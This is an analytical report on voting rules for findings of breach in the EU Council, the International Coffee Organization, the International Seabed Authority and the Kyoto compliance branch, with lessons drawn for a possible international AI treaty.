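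Each country's minister casts a single vote in the Council and cannot divide it to reflect the minority at home. A citizen's influence on the Council's decision is the chance of deciding the national result multiplied by the chance that the country's vote decides the Council's. The first chance is inversely proportional to the square root of the country's population, so the second must be proportional to that square root for citizens of all countries to have equal influence. A country with a hundred times the population of another should therefore have ten times its voting power.

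The same conclusion follows from counting the people a minister outvotes at home. Życzkowski and Słomczyński imagine a union of seven states, three with 1 million people, three with 16 million and one with 49 million. In the largest state, 25 million people favour a proposal and 24 million oppose it. Two-thirds of the people in each of the smallest states and a quarter of those in each middle state also favour it, which makes 39 million supporters out of 100 million. If each minister follows the majority at home, four of the seven states vote yes, and on paper they represent 52 million people. A double majority with both thresholds at one half would pass the proposal against the wishes of 61 per cent of the population. With square-root weights of 1, 4 and 7, the supporters have 10 votes of 22 and the proposal fails. The example was chosen to show this, but under the same assumptions about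 independent voters the result holds on average. Square-root weights with a threshold of one half leave the fewest citizens on the wrong side of their own minister's vote.

The threshold matters too, as Luxembourg's useless vote before 1973 showed. Słomczyński and Życzkowski, in *Penrose voting system and optimal quota*, gave each state a weight proportional to the square root of its population and calculated its Banzhaf index at many different thresholds. For a union of 25 states, the ratio of power to weight came out almost the same for every state when the threshold was 62 per cent. For 27 states the best threshold was about 61.5 per cent. A good approximation is

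Optimal threshold = ½ × (1 + √(total population) ÷ sum of the square roots of the members' populations)

With the 2026 populations, this gives 61.6 per cent (own calculation). Germany would have 10 per cent of the votes and Malta 0.8 per cent, a ratio of 12 to 1, although Germany's population is 145 times Malta's.

The press named the scheme the Jagiellonian compromise, after its inventors' university in Kraków. It would have given the largest states more power than the rules then in force did, but less than the 55/65 rule. About 50 scientists backed it in an open letter to the EU's governments in 2004, according to *Invariably Suboptimal* (2008). *Square root voting in the Council of the European Union* (2007) found that it came closer to Penrose's ideal than the existing rules or the draft constitution. The governments did not adopt it.

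The case for square-root voting depends on whether citizens vote independently. If everyone in a country thinks alike, one citizen's influence is inversely proportional to its population, and the country's votes should be proportional to population. Życzkowski and Słomczyński accept this but point out that nobody has a good model of how opinions cluster, and that the clustering may weaken over time. They prefer to design a lasting rule for the idealised case of independent voters. Petróczy and Csató disagree, citing a 2018 result by Kurz and colleagues that when opinions within each country are correlated, a country's Shapley-Shubik index should be proportional to its population. The election data of Gelman and colleagues also fit a rule based on population better than one based on its square root.

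Both sides assume that the purpose of unequal votes is to give citizens an equal say. That is a good reason for unequal votes on laws that bind citizens, but a weaker one for votes on whether a government has broken a rule, since a minister from a populous country is no better placed to judge the facts.

### Who gained and who lost under the Lisbon rule

The Treaty of Lisbon brought in the 55/65 rule from November 2014. Under its predecessor, the Treaty of Nice, a proposal needed nearly three-quarters of the votes that governments had negotiated for each state, a majority of states and, if a member asked for a check, 62 per cent of the population. Germany had 29 votes, while Spain and Poland, each with about half its population, had 27. Życzkowski and Słomczyński (2004), in *Voting in the European Union*, calculated that in a union of 25 under Nice, Germany's Banzhaf index was 8.6 per cent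 and Poland's was 8.1. Under the first draft of the new rule, which required half the states and 60 per cent of the population, Germany's rose to 13.4 and Poland's fell to 6.7. Spain and Poland led the opposition to the change. Governments postponed the new rule to appease Poland, according to LSE's *The Lisbon Treaty's change to Council voting rules will have important implications* (2014). Until March 2017, any member could still ask for a vote under the old rule.

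LSE reports that most formal analyses found that large and small states gained and medium-sized ones lost, with Poland and Spain among the worst affected, but Poptcheva and Devaney (2014) report that commentators saw small states losing as well. The choice of index may partly explain the disagreement. *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* (Kovács, Petróczy and Pásztor, 2025) calculates both indices for the current members, and Malta's power is twice as large on one as on the other. The last two columns below are this report's own approximate calculations, explained after the table.

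| Member | Share of population | Banzhaf | Shapley-Shubik | Power to prevent | Power to initiate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 18.8% | 12.2% | 18.1% | 0.8 | 0.12 |
| France | 15.2% | 10.1% | 13.6% | 0.7 | 0.10 |
| Poland | 8.2% | 6.2% | 6.6% | 0.4 | 0.06 |
| Hungary | 2.1% | 2.8% | 2.3% | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| Malta | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.8% | 0.1 | 0.02 |

A member's swings equal the number of winning coalitions that include it minus the number that do not. Across all 27 members, a winning coalition of s states therefore contributes s − (27 − s) swings. Winning coalitions average about 16.8 states, so there are about 6.6 swings per winning coalition, and a member's power to prevent is its Banzhaf index times 6.6. Petróczy and Csató find that 13.2 per cent of all coalitions win, and this share can be used to calculate the power to initiate from the power to prevent.

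Germany's power to prevent is close to that of the United States in the IMF under simple majority. Malta has less than a hundredth of Germany's population but about a seventh of Germany's power to prevent, because the Council's rule also requires a majority of states.

The two indices differ because the Banzhaf index assumes that members vote as if by coin toss, whereas the Shapley-Shubik index, as Petróczy and Csató explain, assumes that proposals vary in appeal and that each proposal is equally likely to attract any member. A proposal that appeals to about two-thirds of the members easily wins 15 states, so whether it passes depends on the population count, which favours Germany. Votes on findings seem closer to the second model, since strong evidence should move every government, but neither model accounts for governments that vote out of friendship with the accused state.

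Życzkowski and Słomczyński cite an analysis by Moberg that the double majority is not really double, because the population count has most of the effect. A quick check supports him. If the Council counted only states, 35 per cent of coalitions would win, and if it counted only population, about 17 per cent would (own calculations). Requiring both lowers the share to 13.2 per cent. Most of the difficulty of forming a winning coalition therefore comes from the population threshold, which favours large states.

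Governments could make the Council more decisive with little change in the balance of power among states. Petróczy and Csató find that thresholds of 14 states and 61 per cent of the population would raise the share of winning coalitions to 20.8 per cent, while no state's Shapley-Shubik index would fall by more than 2 per cent of its present value. In 2023 a Franco-German working group proposed a threshold of 60 per cent for both states and population, which would strengthen small states and reduce the share of winning coalitions to 8.4 per cent.

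Changes in membership also shift power without a vote on new weights. Several studies found that Britain's departure mainly helped the large states. Kovács and colleagues estimate the effect of admitting six Western Balkan countries, which would add 3.9 per cent to the population but raise the required number of states from 15 to 19. The smallest members would gain power, while France and Germany, voting as a bloc, would lose about a quarter of their Banzhaf index.

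### France and Germany in 2003

EU rules require governments to keep their budget deficits within 3 per cent of gross domestic product. When a member exceeds the limit, the Council can declare the deficit excessive and recommend that the member correct it by a set date. If the member does too little, the Council can decide that the member has taken no effective action and then give it formal notice. It can go on to fine countries that use the euro up to half a per cent of gross domestic product.

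By June 2003 the Council had declared that its two largest members, Germany and France, had excessive deficits. In the autumn the Commission concluded that neither had done enough and recommended the next two steps. On 25 November the finance ministers voted on the recommendations, which fell short of the required majority. The ministers instead adopted conclusions that put both procedures on hold and recorded the two governments' promises to do better. Austria, Finland, the Netherlands and Spain opposed the conclusions.

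The Council then had 15 members and used weighted votes, from 10 for each of the four largest states to 2 for Luxembourg. The accused state could not vote on its own case, and the threshold was two-thirds of the other members' votes. Germany and France could still vote on each other's cases. Only the twelve euro members voted on formal notice. Without France they had 60 votes, so 40 were enough to pass the notice and 21 to block it. Germany and Italy together had 20, so they could block it with the support of any one other member (own calculation).

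The Commission's proposal would probably have failed even if both accused states had been barred from voting in both cases. The other ten euro members had 50 votes, the threshold would have been 34, and the four states that opposed the conclusions had 20. The proposal would also have failed under one vote per state, because it would have needed eight of the eleven members entitled to vote on France (own calculations). Under either rule, several governments that accepted the compromise would have had to change sides for the proposal to pass.

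The Commission sued, and in July 2004 the Court of Justice held in Case C-27/04 that it could not review the Council's failure to adopt the recommendations, because a vote that falls short of the required majority produces no decision to annul. It did annul the Council's conclusions to the extent that they suspended the procedures and altered the Council's earlier recommendations, because the Council could do neither outside the treaty's own procedure. The ruling undid the compromise but left the Commission's recommendations unadopted. Since 2011, some sanctions under the deficit rules have taken effect on the Commission's recommendation unless a qualified majority of the Council rejects them.

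### Hungary in 2022

A regulation adopted in 2020 lets the Council suspend EU funding to a member state when its breaches of the rule of law threaten the Union's budget. The Commission proposes the measure and the Council decides under the 55/65 rule within three months. Unlike the deficit rules, the regulation allows the accused state to vote. Hungary and Poland challenged the regulation in the Court of Justice and lost in February 2022.

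In September 2022 the Commission proposed suspending about €7.5 billion of Hungary's regional development funds, mainly over corruption and the award of public contracts. Hungary promised 17 reforms, but at the end of November the Commission judged them incomplete and still recommended suspending the full amount. On 15 December the Council suspended about €6.3 billion and barred new EU commitments to the public trusts that run many Hungarian universities.

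With just over 2 per cent of the Union's population, Hungary could have blocked the decision only with twelve allies, or with at least three that held another 33 per cent. Its traditional partners in the Visegrád group, Poland, Czechia and Slovakia, would have brought the total to about 14 per cent. They were also not united behind Hungary, and Kovács and colleagues note that disagreement over Russia's invasion of Ukraine had strained the group.

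The Council justified the lower figure by the reforms Hungary had already carried out. But Hungary had also been holding up an €18 billion loan to Ukraine and a minimum tax on large companies, both of which needed unanimity. It dropped its objections in a deal in which the other governments approved its post-pandemic recovery plan and reduced the suspension. Hungary thus used its veto on other matters to reduce the penalty for a finding it lacked the votes to block. In December 2023, on the eve of a summit at which Hungary was threatening to block decisions on Ukraine, the Commission released about €10 billion that it had withheld under separate rules.

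The suspension stayed in place. At the end of 2024 Hungary permanently lost about €1 billion of the suspended money, because EU commitments lapse if a member does not use them in time. More was due to lapse each year the suspension lasted.

### How much the size of the accused explains

The two outcomes appear to support the entrenchment objection, since two large members escaped the next step in 2003 and a small one lost billions in 2022. The deficit rules allow a better comparison because the Council has applied them to many members. In early 2005 it decided that Greece had taken no effective action and gave it formal notice, which France and Germany had avoided just over a year earlier. Greece was small, but it had also admitted that its past deficit figures were wrong, which made its breach more serious.

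Other cases are evidence against size as the explanation. In March 2006 the Council gave Germany formal notice too, and a new German government did not oppose it. The Council also treated Spain and Portugal alike, although Spain had more than four times Portugal's population. In July 2016 it decided on the same day that neither had taken effective action, and it later set both fines at zero. These two cases are close to the matched pair that the IMF's history lacks, but they aren't conclusive, because both countries were recovering from the same debt crisis and neither was one of the largest members.

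Several other differences between 2003 and 2022 could explain much of the contrast. France and Germany were accused together and could vote for each other, while Hungary was the only state accused. Many of the governments judging France and Germany had reason to expect the same charge, and by the end of 2005 the Council had declared deficits excessive in half of the twelve euro members. Leniency in 2003 was therefore also a way for governments to protect themselves, whereas few governments in 2022 expected to be in Hungary's position.

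The cases also differed on their merits. Many economists thought it unwise to force budget cuts during a slowdown, and in 2002 the Commission's own president, Romano Prodi, had called the deficit rules "stupid". As with the dollar's break with gold in 1971, the judges no longer fully believed in the rule that had been broken. The penalties also differed, since a fine would have required France or Germany to pay, while suspending Hungary's money only required the other members to stop paying. The governments that paid most into the budget had an interest in stopping.

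The threshold mattered too, and comparing two procedures against Hungary shows its effect with size held constant. In September 2018 the European Parliament triggered a separate procedure against Hungary under Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union, partly over the same conduct. Under Article 7, deciding that there is a clear risk of a serious breach needs four-fifths of the states, and finding an actual breach needs the agreement of all the other states. Poland was facing the procedure as well, and the two governments had promised to protect each other. By December 2022 the Council had held several hearings on Hungary but no vote. Hungary had the same allies under the 55/65 rule, but there the Council did reach a decision against it.

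Size would still have helped a large state in Hungary's place. If Italy, Poland and Slovakia had sided with Hungary, the four would have lost the vote, with 24.8 per cent of the population on the 2026 figures. If the accused had been Germany, the same three allies would have brought its side to 41.2 per cent, enough to block the decision (own calculation). France and Germany did not need this advantage in 2003, because enough governments preferred to let them off. It would matter more for a large state with few allies, but the accused was not such a state in either 2003 or 2022.

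## Coffee and the seabed: separate majorities for economic groups

Unlike the Council of the European Union, the bodies that administer the International Coffee Agreements and the rules on deep-sea mining sort their members into groups by economic role. One group can block a decision that the others support. An AI agreement that gave AI-capable states their own group would work in much the same way.

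### How the coffee votes work

Governments made the first International Coffee Agreement in 1962 and have since negotiated seven successors. For much of the period before 1989, the agreements limited how much coffee each exporting country could sell, to keep prices up. The International Coffee Organization in London administers them, and every member sits on its Council.

Net exporters of coffee together hold 1,000 votes on the Council, and net importers together hold another 1,000. A distributed majority, the agreements' term for a concurrent majority, is a majority of the votes in each group, counted separately. FCDO (1965), the British government's edition of the 1962 agreement, already contains this definition.

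Each member gets five basic votes. The rest of each side's 1,000 votes are divided according to how much coffee members exported or imported over the previous four calendar years. Forethought suggests that weighted voting suited commodity bodies because their functions were narrow and trade was an obvious basis for the weights. According to the International Coffee Organization's *Redistribution of votes in the Council for coffee year 2025/26* (2026), Brazil had 358 of the exporters' votes in March 2026, Colombia 103 and Vietnam 97. Gabon, which had exported no coffee, had only its five basic votes. The organisation was still using the formula of the 2007 agreement. Under the International Coffee Organization's *International Coffee Agreement 2022* (2022), half of the proportional votes would depend on the value of members' trade, which would favour countries that sell more expensive beans.

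### Findings that need both sides

The International Coffee Organization's *International Coffee Agreement* (1994) sets an explicit voting rule for findings of breach. Any member may complain to the Council that another has failed to meet its obligations. The Council can find a breach only by a distributed simple majority, meaning more than half of the votes cast by exporters and more than half of those cast by importers. The finding must specify the nature of the breach.

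Penalties need more support. The Council needs two-thirds of the votes on each side to suspend the member's voting rights until it complies. It may exclude the member by the same majority if it also decides that the breach significantly impairs the operation of the agreement. As in the IMF, the threshold is lowest for the first step.

In disputes about what the agreement meant, a majority of the members, or members with a third of all votes, could require the Council to consult a panel before it ruled. Exporters nominated two of the panel's five members, importers nominated two, and those four chose the chairman. The panel only gave advice, and the Council decided the dispute.

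Requiring separate majorities of exporters and importers prevents either group from condemning the other's members on its own. In March 2026 the organisation had 28 exporting members in good enough financial standing to vote, and 7 importing members, 2 of which had lost their votes over unpaid contributions. With one vote per state, the exporters could have found against any importer without the other importers' support. Under the 1994 rule, they would have needed the support of importers holding more than half of the importers' votes.

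The same rule makes it easier to block a finding. In a single count of 2,000 votes, an accused exporter would need 1,000 votes to block it. When the Council counts exporters and importers separately, the accused needs only 500 exporter votes, a quarter of the total (own calculation). A finding could fail even if it had the support of all the importers and of exporters holding nearly half of the exporter votes.

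That would matter less if exporters did not want to protect one another, and under the old export limits they often had reason not to. An exporter that sold more than its share took customers from those that kept to theirs and pushed down the price for everyone. Importers had more mixed interests, because their consumers benefited from cheap coffee. The group most willing to enforce a limit may therefore be the one that has to obey it. Capable states under a common limit on AI development might be in a similar position, since each would want to know that the others were not getting ahead.

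### The cap on a dominant member

Separate majorities do not prevent one member from dominating its own side. If Brazil held 600 of the exporters' 1,000 votes, it could block any finding against itself or another exporter. The 1994 agreement therefore capped each member at 400 votes. Any excess went to the other members on the same side, so each side's total stayed at 1,000.

Whether a cap removes a veto depends on the voting threshold. If every member votes, one member can block a decision with 500 of its side's 1,000 votes under a simple majority, 334 under a two-thirds rule and 301 under a 70 per cent rule (own calculation). A cap of 400 therefore prevents a single-member veto over findings but not over suspension or exclusion.

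In the 1960s the United States was the largest coffee importer. The Senate Finance Committee, reporting to the 89th Congress (1965–66), assured senators that the country would hold at least 400 of the importers' 1,000 votes. Practically all important decisions needed two-thirds of the exporters' votes and two-thirds of the importers', so the United States could block them.

The 1994 agreement lets the Council overcome a lone opponent by voting again. If no more than three exporters or three importers defeat a two-thirds decision, the Council can repeat the vote within 48 hours. If no more than two defeat it again, the Council can hold a third vote within 24 hours, and the proposal then passes if only one exporter or one importer blocks it. Each repeat needs the support of a majority of the members present and a distributed simple majority, which a member with 400 votes cannot defeat alone.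 A dominant member without an ally could therefore delay its own exclusion for up to three days but not prevent it.

Even without a veto, a member near the cap is hard to outvote. With the votes of March 2026, a simple majority of exporters would take 501 votes. If Brazil voted against, its accusers would need 78 per cent of the remaining 642. If the other 27 exporters voted at random, their small votes would mostly cancel out, as in the IMF, and Brazil's 358 votes would decide the exporters' result more than nine times in ten (own calculations; the last figure is approximate).

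The cap also has exceptions. A member may authorise another on its side to cast its votes, and the 1994 agreement exempts these proxy votes from the limit. The agreement also allows the European Community to cast its member states' votes as a block on matters within its competence, even though no single state could hold as many.

### How the protection of large members grew

The coffee organisation still used distributed two-thirds majorities under its 2001 agreement (Irish Department of Foreign Affairs, 2002). The 2007 agreement (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 2019) has a single rule for all decisions. The Council tries to reach consensus and, if it cannot, requires a 70 per cent majority on each side. The 2022 agreement keeps this rule.

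Neither text has a separate clause on findings of breach. Both require the Council to set up a procedure for disputes and complaints, and both let it exclude a member whose breach significantly impairs the agreement. The general rule therefore applies to both the finding of breach and the penalty.

| | 1994 agreement | 2007 and 2022 agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Most votes one member may hold on its side | 400 of 1,000 | 666 of 1,000 |
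| Finding of breach | More than half of the votes cast on each side | Consensus or, failing that, 70% on each side |
| Exclusion | Two-thirds of the votes cast on each side | Consensus or, failing that, 70% on each side |
| Exclusion that only one large member opposes | Can pass at the third vote | Fails if that member has more than 30% of its side's votes |

All of these changes help large members. In 2026 the European Union, now a single voting member, accounted for 82 per cent of the members' coffee imports. It had 666 of the importers' votes under the cap and would have had about 795 without it (own calculation). The cap stops the Union from reaching 70 per cent alone, but the Union still has more than twice the votes it needs to block. In Coleman's terms, the cap limits the Union's power to initiate action but not its power to prevent it.

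Brazil also has a veto, since it holds 358 votes and any group with more than 300 can block a finding. If every other exporter voted to find Brazil in breach, they would reach only 64 per cent. Colombia, with 103 votes, would need allies holding nearly 200 more to block one. To remove the veto while keeping the 70 per cent threshold, the drafters would have had to set the cap at 300.

The two recent agreements are also inconsistent about how to count a distributed majority. Their definition of the term refers to 70 per cent of the votes of the members present and voting on each side, while the article on decisions refers to 70 per cent of the members. If the Council counted members, Brazil would be one of 28 exporters and would need eight allies to block a decision (own calculation). Counting votes is the more natural reading because the article uses the defined term, but an accused member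 and its accusers would have reason to dispute this.

The cap is probably higher because the European Union joined as a single member, and a limit of 400 would have given it only half the importers' votes that its trade would give it. Under the 2007 agreement, the cap also reduces what the Union pays, because contributions follow votes. The 2022 agreement bases contributions on trade instead, so a member could pay in proportion to its full trade while the cap still limited its votes. That would weaken the link between paying and voting that supporters of weighted votes have usually relied on.

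### Breaches in the coffee organisation

There is no well-known case in which the Council used a distributed majority to find a member in breach. The best-known dispute involving a dominant member went to arbitrators. In the late 1960s American coffee companies complained that Brazil taxed exports of green beans but not of soluble coffee, which gave Brazilian processors cheaper raw material. The 1968 agreement provided for arbitration of such complaints, and a panel sided with the United States in 1969. Brazil then taxed soluble coffee shipped there. Brazil's votes in the Council could not affect the panel's decision, though American buying power must have made the decision easier to accept.

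The organisation does routinely punish one kind of breach, and it needs no vote to establish that the breach occurred. A member that has not paid its contribution within six months of the due date loses its voting rights until it pays. By March 2026, Russia, the third-largest importing member by votes, had lost its voting rights under this rule. It owed about £217,000, more than any other member. Fourteen exporting countries with longer arrears had lost their membership rights.

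These penalties also changed the balance among the members in good standing. In the International Coffee Organization's *Distribution of votes for the calculation of contributions for coffee year 2025/26* (2025), redistributing the votes of the 14 suspended exporters raised Brazil's total from 325 to 358. If an AI treaty redistributed votes in this way, each suspension of a small member would make it slightly harder to reach a finding against a large one.

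An automatic penalty works here, as in the French case of 1948, because whether a member has paid is a plain fact. It also reached a member of some size, which the IMF's voted penalties have not. But Russia lost little, since the organisation no longer limits exports and its Council makes few decisions that would hurt a country without a vote.

A veto has not kept every large member in the organisation either. The United States withdrew in 2018 and is not among the importing members in 2026.

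### The seabed Council and its chambers

The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea provided for the International Seabed Authority, which covers only the ocean floor beyond national jurisdiction. A 1994 agreement rewrote the Authority's voting rules to win over industrial countries that had refused to join. The Authority's Council has 36 members, elected by the Assembly of all member states. Twelve of them sit in three groups of four, and each group votes as a separate chamber.

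| Members of the Council | Seats | Voting chamber |
|---|---|---|
| Large consumers or importers of the minerals found on the seabed | 4 | Their own |
| States among the eight largest investors in seabed mining | 4 | Their own |
| Major exporters of the same minerals from mines on land | 4 | Their own |
| Developing states with special interests, such as islands and landlocked countries | 6 | Shared with the developing states in regional seats |
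| States elected to balance the regions | 18 | Developing states share the chamber above; the others have none |

The Council tries to decide by consensus. If it cannot, the 1994 Agreement requires a two-thirds majority of members present and voting for decisions of substance, and a majority in any one chamber can block a decision by opposing it. A chamber whose members all abstain therefore cannot block a decision, although Forethought describes the chambers as having to vote in favour.

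Three of the four investor states can therefore defeat a proposal that the other 33 members support. Without the chambers, defeating it would take 13 votes. If states could vote on their own cases, an investor state would need two allies from its chamber, while a European state in a regional seat, which belongs to no chamber, would need twelve from anywhere in the Council (own calculations).

Each chamber protects an economic interest. Countries with mines on land lose if cheap metal from the seabed floods the market, investors lose if the Authority makes mining unprofitable, and consumers want a secure supply. Those interests justify giving each group a say over how much mining takes place and on what terms, but not the power to block findings against investors. The investor chamber is one of the closest existing parallels to a chamber of capable states, because its members are the states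 whose companies and agencies do the restricted work. The Kyoto Protocol's enforcement branch also needs majorities in two groups.

A state that qualifies for more than one group can sit in only one. China has sat with the consumers, although it sponsors more exploration contracts than any other state. Governments therefore partly choose which chamber a state belongs to, and an AI-capable state could choose the group in which its vote would protect it best.

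The 1994 Agreement also reserves a seat among the consumers for the country that had the largest economy when the Convention took effect, the United States, if it wants one. The United States signed the Agreement, but the Senate has never approved the Convention. The chambers and the reserved seat did not overcome domestic objections to the treaty as a whole, so the lack of weighted voting, to which Forethought attributes the American absence, does not fully explain it.

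The Agreement reverses the default for plans to explore or mine. When the Authority's Legal and Technical Commission, a body of elected experts, recommends approving a plan, it goes ahead unless the Council rejects it by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority in every chamber. Two of the four investors can therefore block a rejection by voting for the plan, since a tie is not a majority. If the Council takes no decision within the prescribed period, normally 60 days, the plan is approved. An AI treaty could use a similar rule for findings, under which an expert body's report of a breach would stand unless every chamber voted to reject it.

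### Who decides on a breach of the seabed rules

When the accused is a member state, the Council cannot settle the matter itself. It can draw the Assembly's attention to noncompliance and bring a case before the Seabed Disputes Chamber, which is a court and not one of the voting chambers. Its eleven judges come from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in Hamburg. On the Council's recommendation, the Assembly may suspend a state's membership rights for gross and persistent violations, but only after the judges have found that such violations took place.

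The voting chambers therefore control whether the Authority sues, and the judges decide the case. The 1982 Convention, which had no voting chambers, would have required a three-quarters vote of the Council to bring a case against a contractor or its sponsoring state. Under the 1994 rule, three investor states can stop the Authority from suing, but they cannot stop another member, because any state party can take another to the judges over the seabed rules. The investors' block is therefore much less serious than it would be if a Council vote were the only way to establish a breach, though this second route depends on some government's willingness to sue.

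The Council has more power over contractors, the companies and state agencies that hold exploration contracts under a member state's sponsorship. It may fine a contractor, or suspend or end its contract for serious, persistent and wilful violations after warnings. Except in an environmental emergency, the Authority cannot carry out such a penalty until the contractor has had a reasonable opportunity to challenge it before the judges or arbitrators. The legal review therefore comes after the Council's vote, not before it as it does for a state.

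The division between state and contractor also limits the state's responsibility for violations. In a 2011 advisory opinion, the Seabed Disputes Chamber held that a sponsoring state must exercise due diligence over its contractor but is not automatically responsible for every breach the contractor commits. A state that adopted and enforced adequate laws could be blameless while its contractor was in breach. The same question of state responsibility would arise under an AI treaty wherever private companies did the development.

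### The inquiry of July 2025

Two subsidiaries of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, hold exploration contracts in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone of the Pacific. Nauru sponsors Nauru Ocean Resources, and Tonga sponsors Tonga Offshore Mining. The Authority had not yet adopted regulations for commercial mining when President Trump ordered his government in April 2025 to speed up permits for seabed mining. Days later the company's American subsidiary applied for a permit under a 1980 United States law that lets the government license mining beyond national waters. The United States is not a member of the Authority.

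In July 2025 the Council asked the Legal and Technical Commission to investigate whether contractors were meeting their obligations and to report back. The difficult question is whether a contractor breaks its contract when a related company seeks rights over the same seabed from a government outside the system. The Convention bars anyone from acquiring rights to these minerals except under its rules. The Metals Company maintains that its American application is lawful, and it can point out that the companies that signed the contracts did not file it.

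The Council's decision of July 2025, the last step considered here, made no finding. Any later decision to penalise a contractor would need consensus or a vote under the chamber rule. The chambers would probably give The Metals Company little protection in such a vote. Nauru and Tonga are not large investors, and the government that encouraged the application has no vote. The investor states' contractors have spent years and large sums working through the Authority, and their contracts would lose value if a competitor obtained the same minerals by another route. As with the old coffee limits, the accused's economic group has a reason to enforce the rules.

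The Council also has influence when contracts come up for renewal. Nauru Ocean Resources' fifteen-year contract, signed in July 2011, was due to expire in July 2026 unless the Authority extended it. Under the 1994 Agreement, a contractor that asks for an extension must have tried in good faith to meet the requirements of its plan of work or show that economic conditions do not yet justify mining. The Authority may therefore have to judge a contractor's conduct without voting on a finding of breach.

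Losing a contract would be a severe penalty for a firm that could mine only with the Authority's permission. It would matter much less to a firm with an American permit, if that firm could find buyers and a port that would accept the minerals.

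## The Kyoto Protocol's enforcement branch: a separate majority for the states that can be found in breach

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries but not those of developing ones. Its compliance rules required a separate majority of the industrialised countries for a finding of breach, a safeguard that investor states in the seabed Council lack. The industrialised countries were also the only ones that the voting body could find in breach. Kyoto is therefore the closest precedent for an AI agreement in which the capable states would be the most likely to be accused and every finding would need their consent as a group.

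### How the branch decides

The Protocol belongs to the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), whose Annex I lists the industrialised countries, including former communist countries that were moving to market economies. Under the UNFCCC's *Procedures and mechanisms relating to compliance under the Kyoto Protocol* (2001), a Compliance Committee of twenty people has two branches of ten. The facilitative branch gives advice and early warnings. The enforcement branch has jurisdiction only over Annex I countries, and decides whether one has exceeded its emissions target, broken the rules on measuring and reporting emissions, or failed to meet the conditions for carbon trading.

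Each branch has one member from each of the five UN regional groups, one from the small island states, two more from Annex I countries and two more from the rest. The members from the two European groups normally come from Annex I countries, so there are usually four Annex I members and six others. The branch must first try for consensus. If that fails, a decision needs three-quarters of the members voting. In the enforcement branch it also needs a majority of the Annex I members voting and a majority of the others voting. Abstentions count for neither side, whereas in the Council of the European Union they help the accused.

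Members serve as individuals, and those on the enforcement branch must have legal experience. The UNFCCC's *Rules of procedure of the Compliance Committee of the Kyoto Protocol* (2022) require them to swear to act impartially and to step aside when they have a conflict of interest. The accused government can argue its case at a hearing, but it cannot be present while the branch decides and does not itself have a vote.

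Most cases begin with a team of experts who review each country's reports, though any government can also bring a case against another. If the branch takes up a case, it may adopt a preliminary finding. It must confirm that finding if the accused country does not contest it within ten weeks.

### The bargain over seats

The separate majorities came out of a dispute over who would sit on the branch. According to UNFCCC's history of the system, the committee's membership was one of the main compliance questions still open when climate talks broke down in The Hague in November 2000. *Report to CAN on Compliance Section of Marrakech Accords* (Wiser, 2001), written for a coalition of environmental groups, describes how governments settled it.

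The Umbrella Group, which in Wiser's account meant Japan, Canada, Russia and Australia, insisted that Annex I countries have an outright majority on the enforcement branch because only they would come before it. The developing countries, negotiating as the G-77 and China, wanted seats divided by region. They won this in Bonn in July 2001, which left Annex I countries with four of the ten seats. The separate majorities were the compensation, and Wiser thought they should reassure Annex I governments that feared unfair or politically motivated decisions. But he also reported that the seat rule had made some Umbrella Group members more resistant to a mandatory system, so the separate majorities only partly reassured them.

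Members of the enforcement branch were supposed to be independent, but Wiser notes that most governments believed they might decide cases in the interests of their home countries or regions. To reassure these governments, the negotiators relied more on the voting rule than on the members' oath.

The Umbrella Group could press its demands because the Protocol could not take effect without some of its members. Annex I countries that had produced 55 per cent of Annex I carbon dioxide emissions in 1990 had to ratify it first. The United States, with 36 per cent, had rejected it in March 2001. Russia had 17.4 per cent and Japan 8.5, so Russia alone could now block it, and so could Japan together with either Canada or Australia (own calculation). Wiser complains that the Umbrella Group presented each of its many demands as a "ratification issue".

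In return, developing countries obtained a right of appeal to the meeting of all the parties, where they have most of the votes. A country that the branch finds over its target may appeal only on the ground that it was denied due process. The finding stands during the appeal, and overturning it takes three-quarters of the votes.

### What the separate majorities change

Suppose that all ten members vote, four from Annex I and six others. Three-quarters of ten is seven and a half, so a finding needs eight votes, and any three opponents can block it. A finding also needs a majority of the Annex I members, which is three of the four, so two of them can block a finding that the other eight members support. The separate majority required among the six other members adds nothing when everyone votes, since any eight votes include at least four of theirs.

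| All ten members voting (own calculation) | Three-quarters alone | With separate majorities |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest blocking coalition | Any 3 members | 2 Annex I members, or any 3 members |
| Winning coalitions, out of 1,024 | 56 | 50 |
| Swings of each Annex I member | 36 | 36 |
| Swings of each other member | 36 | 30 |
| Banzhaf index, Annex I member | 10% | 11.1% |
| Banzhaf index, other member | 10% | 9.3% |
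| Power to prevent, Annex I member | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Power to prevent, other member | 0.64 | 0.60 |

Under the three-quarters rule alone, the winning coalitions are the 45 with eight members, the 10 with nine and the one with all ten. The separate majorities remove only the six coalitions of eight that lack two Annex I members. Each member outside Annex I belonged to all six, so it loses six swings. Each Annex I member belonged to three of them, so it loses three swings, but it gains three in the coalitions of nine that lack one other Annex I member. Those coalitions could win without it under the three-quarters rule alone, but they cannot when the separate majorities are also required.

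The separate majorities probably matter more in practice than these figures suggest. An Annex I member has as many swings as before, and its Banzhaf index rises by only about one percentage point, but the index counts all 1,024 coalitions equally, and few of them would arise in a real case. When a review team has already documented a breach, most of the branch will probably vote yes, and those who vote no are likely to come from countries that could face the same charge. The six coalitions that the rule removes all fit this pattern.

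The effect is clearer if we assume that the six other members all vote for a finding and each Annex I member decides by coin toss. Under the three-quarters rule alone, the finding needs two Annex I votes and passes 11 times in 16. With the separate majorities added, it needs three and passes 5 times in 16. Even if the evidence is good enough that each Annex I member votes yes four times in five, the separate majorities raise the chance that the finding fails from about 3 per cent to about 18 per cent (own calculations).

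In the coin-toss version, a given Annex I member's vote has a three in eight chance of deciding the result under both rules, but the point at which it decides has changed. Under the old threshold, a single Annex I member could get a finding through when most of its Annex I colleagues opposed it, while under the new one it can stop a finding that half of the Annex I members support. Both cases count equally as swings, but they have opposite effects for the accused state.

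The Umbrella Group therefore left Bonn with better protection than it had asked for. If Annex I countries had held six of the ten seats and the branch had decided by simple majority, an accused country would have needed five of those six to vote no whenever the other four members voted yes. Under a three-quarters rule, it would have needed three. Under the rule the governments adopted, it needs two (own calculation). A majority of seats would have let the Annex I members pass findings without the developing countries, but that was of little use to a government worried about being found in breach itself.

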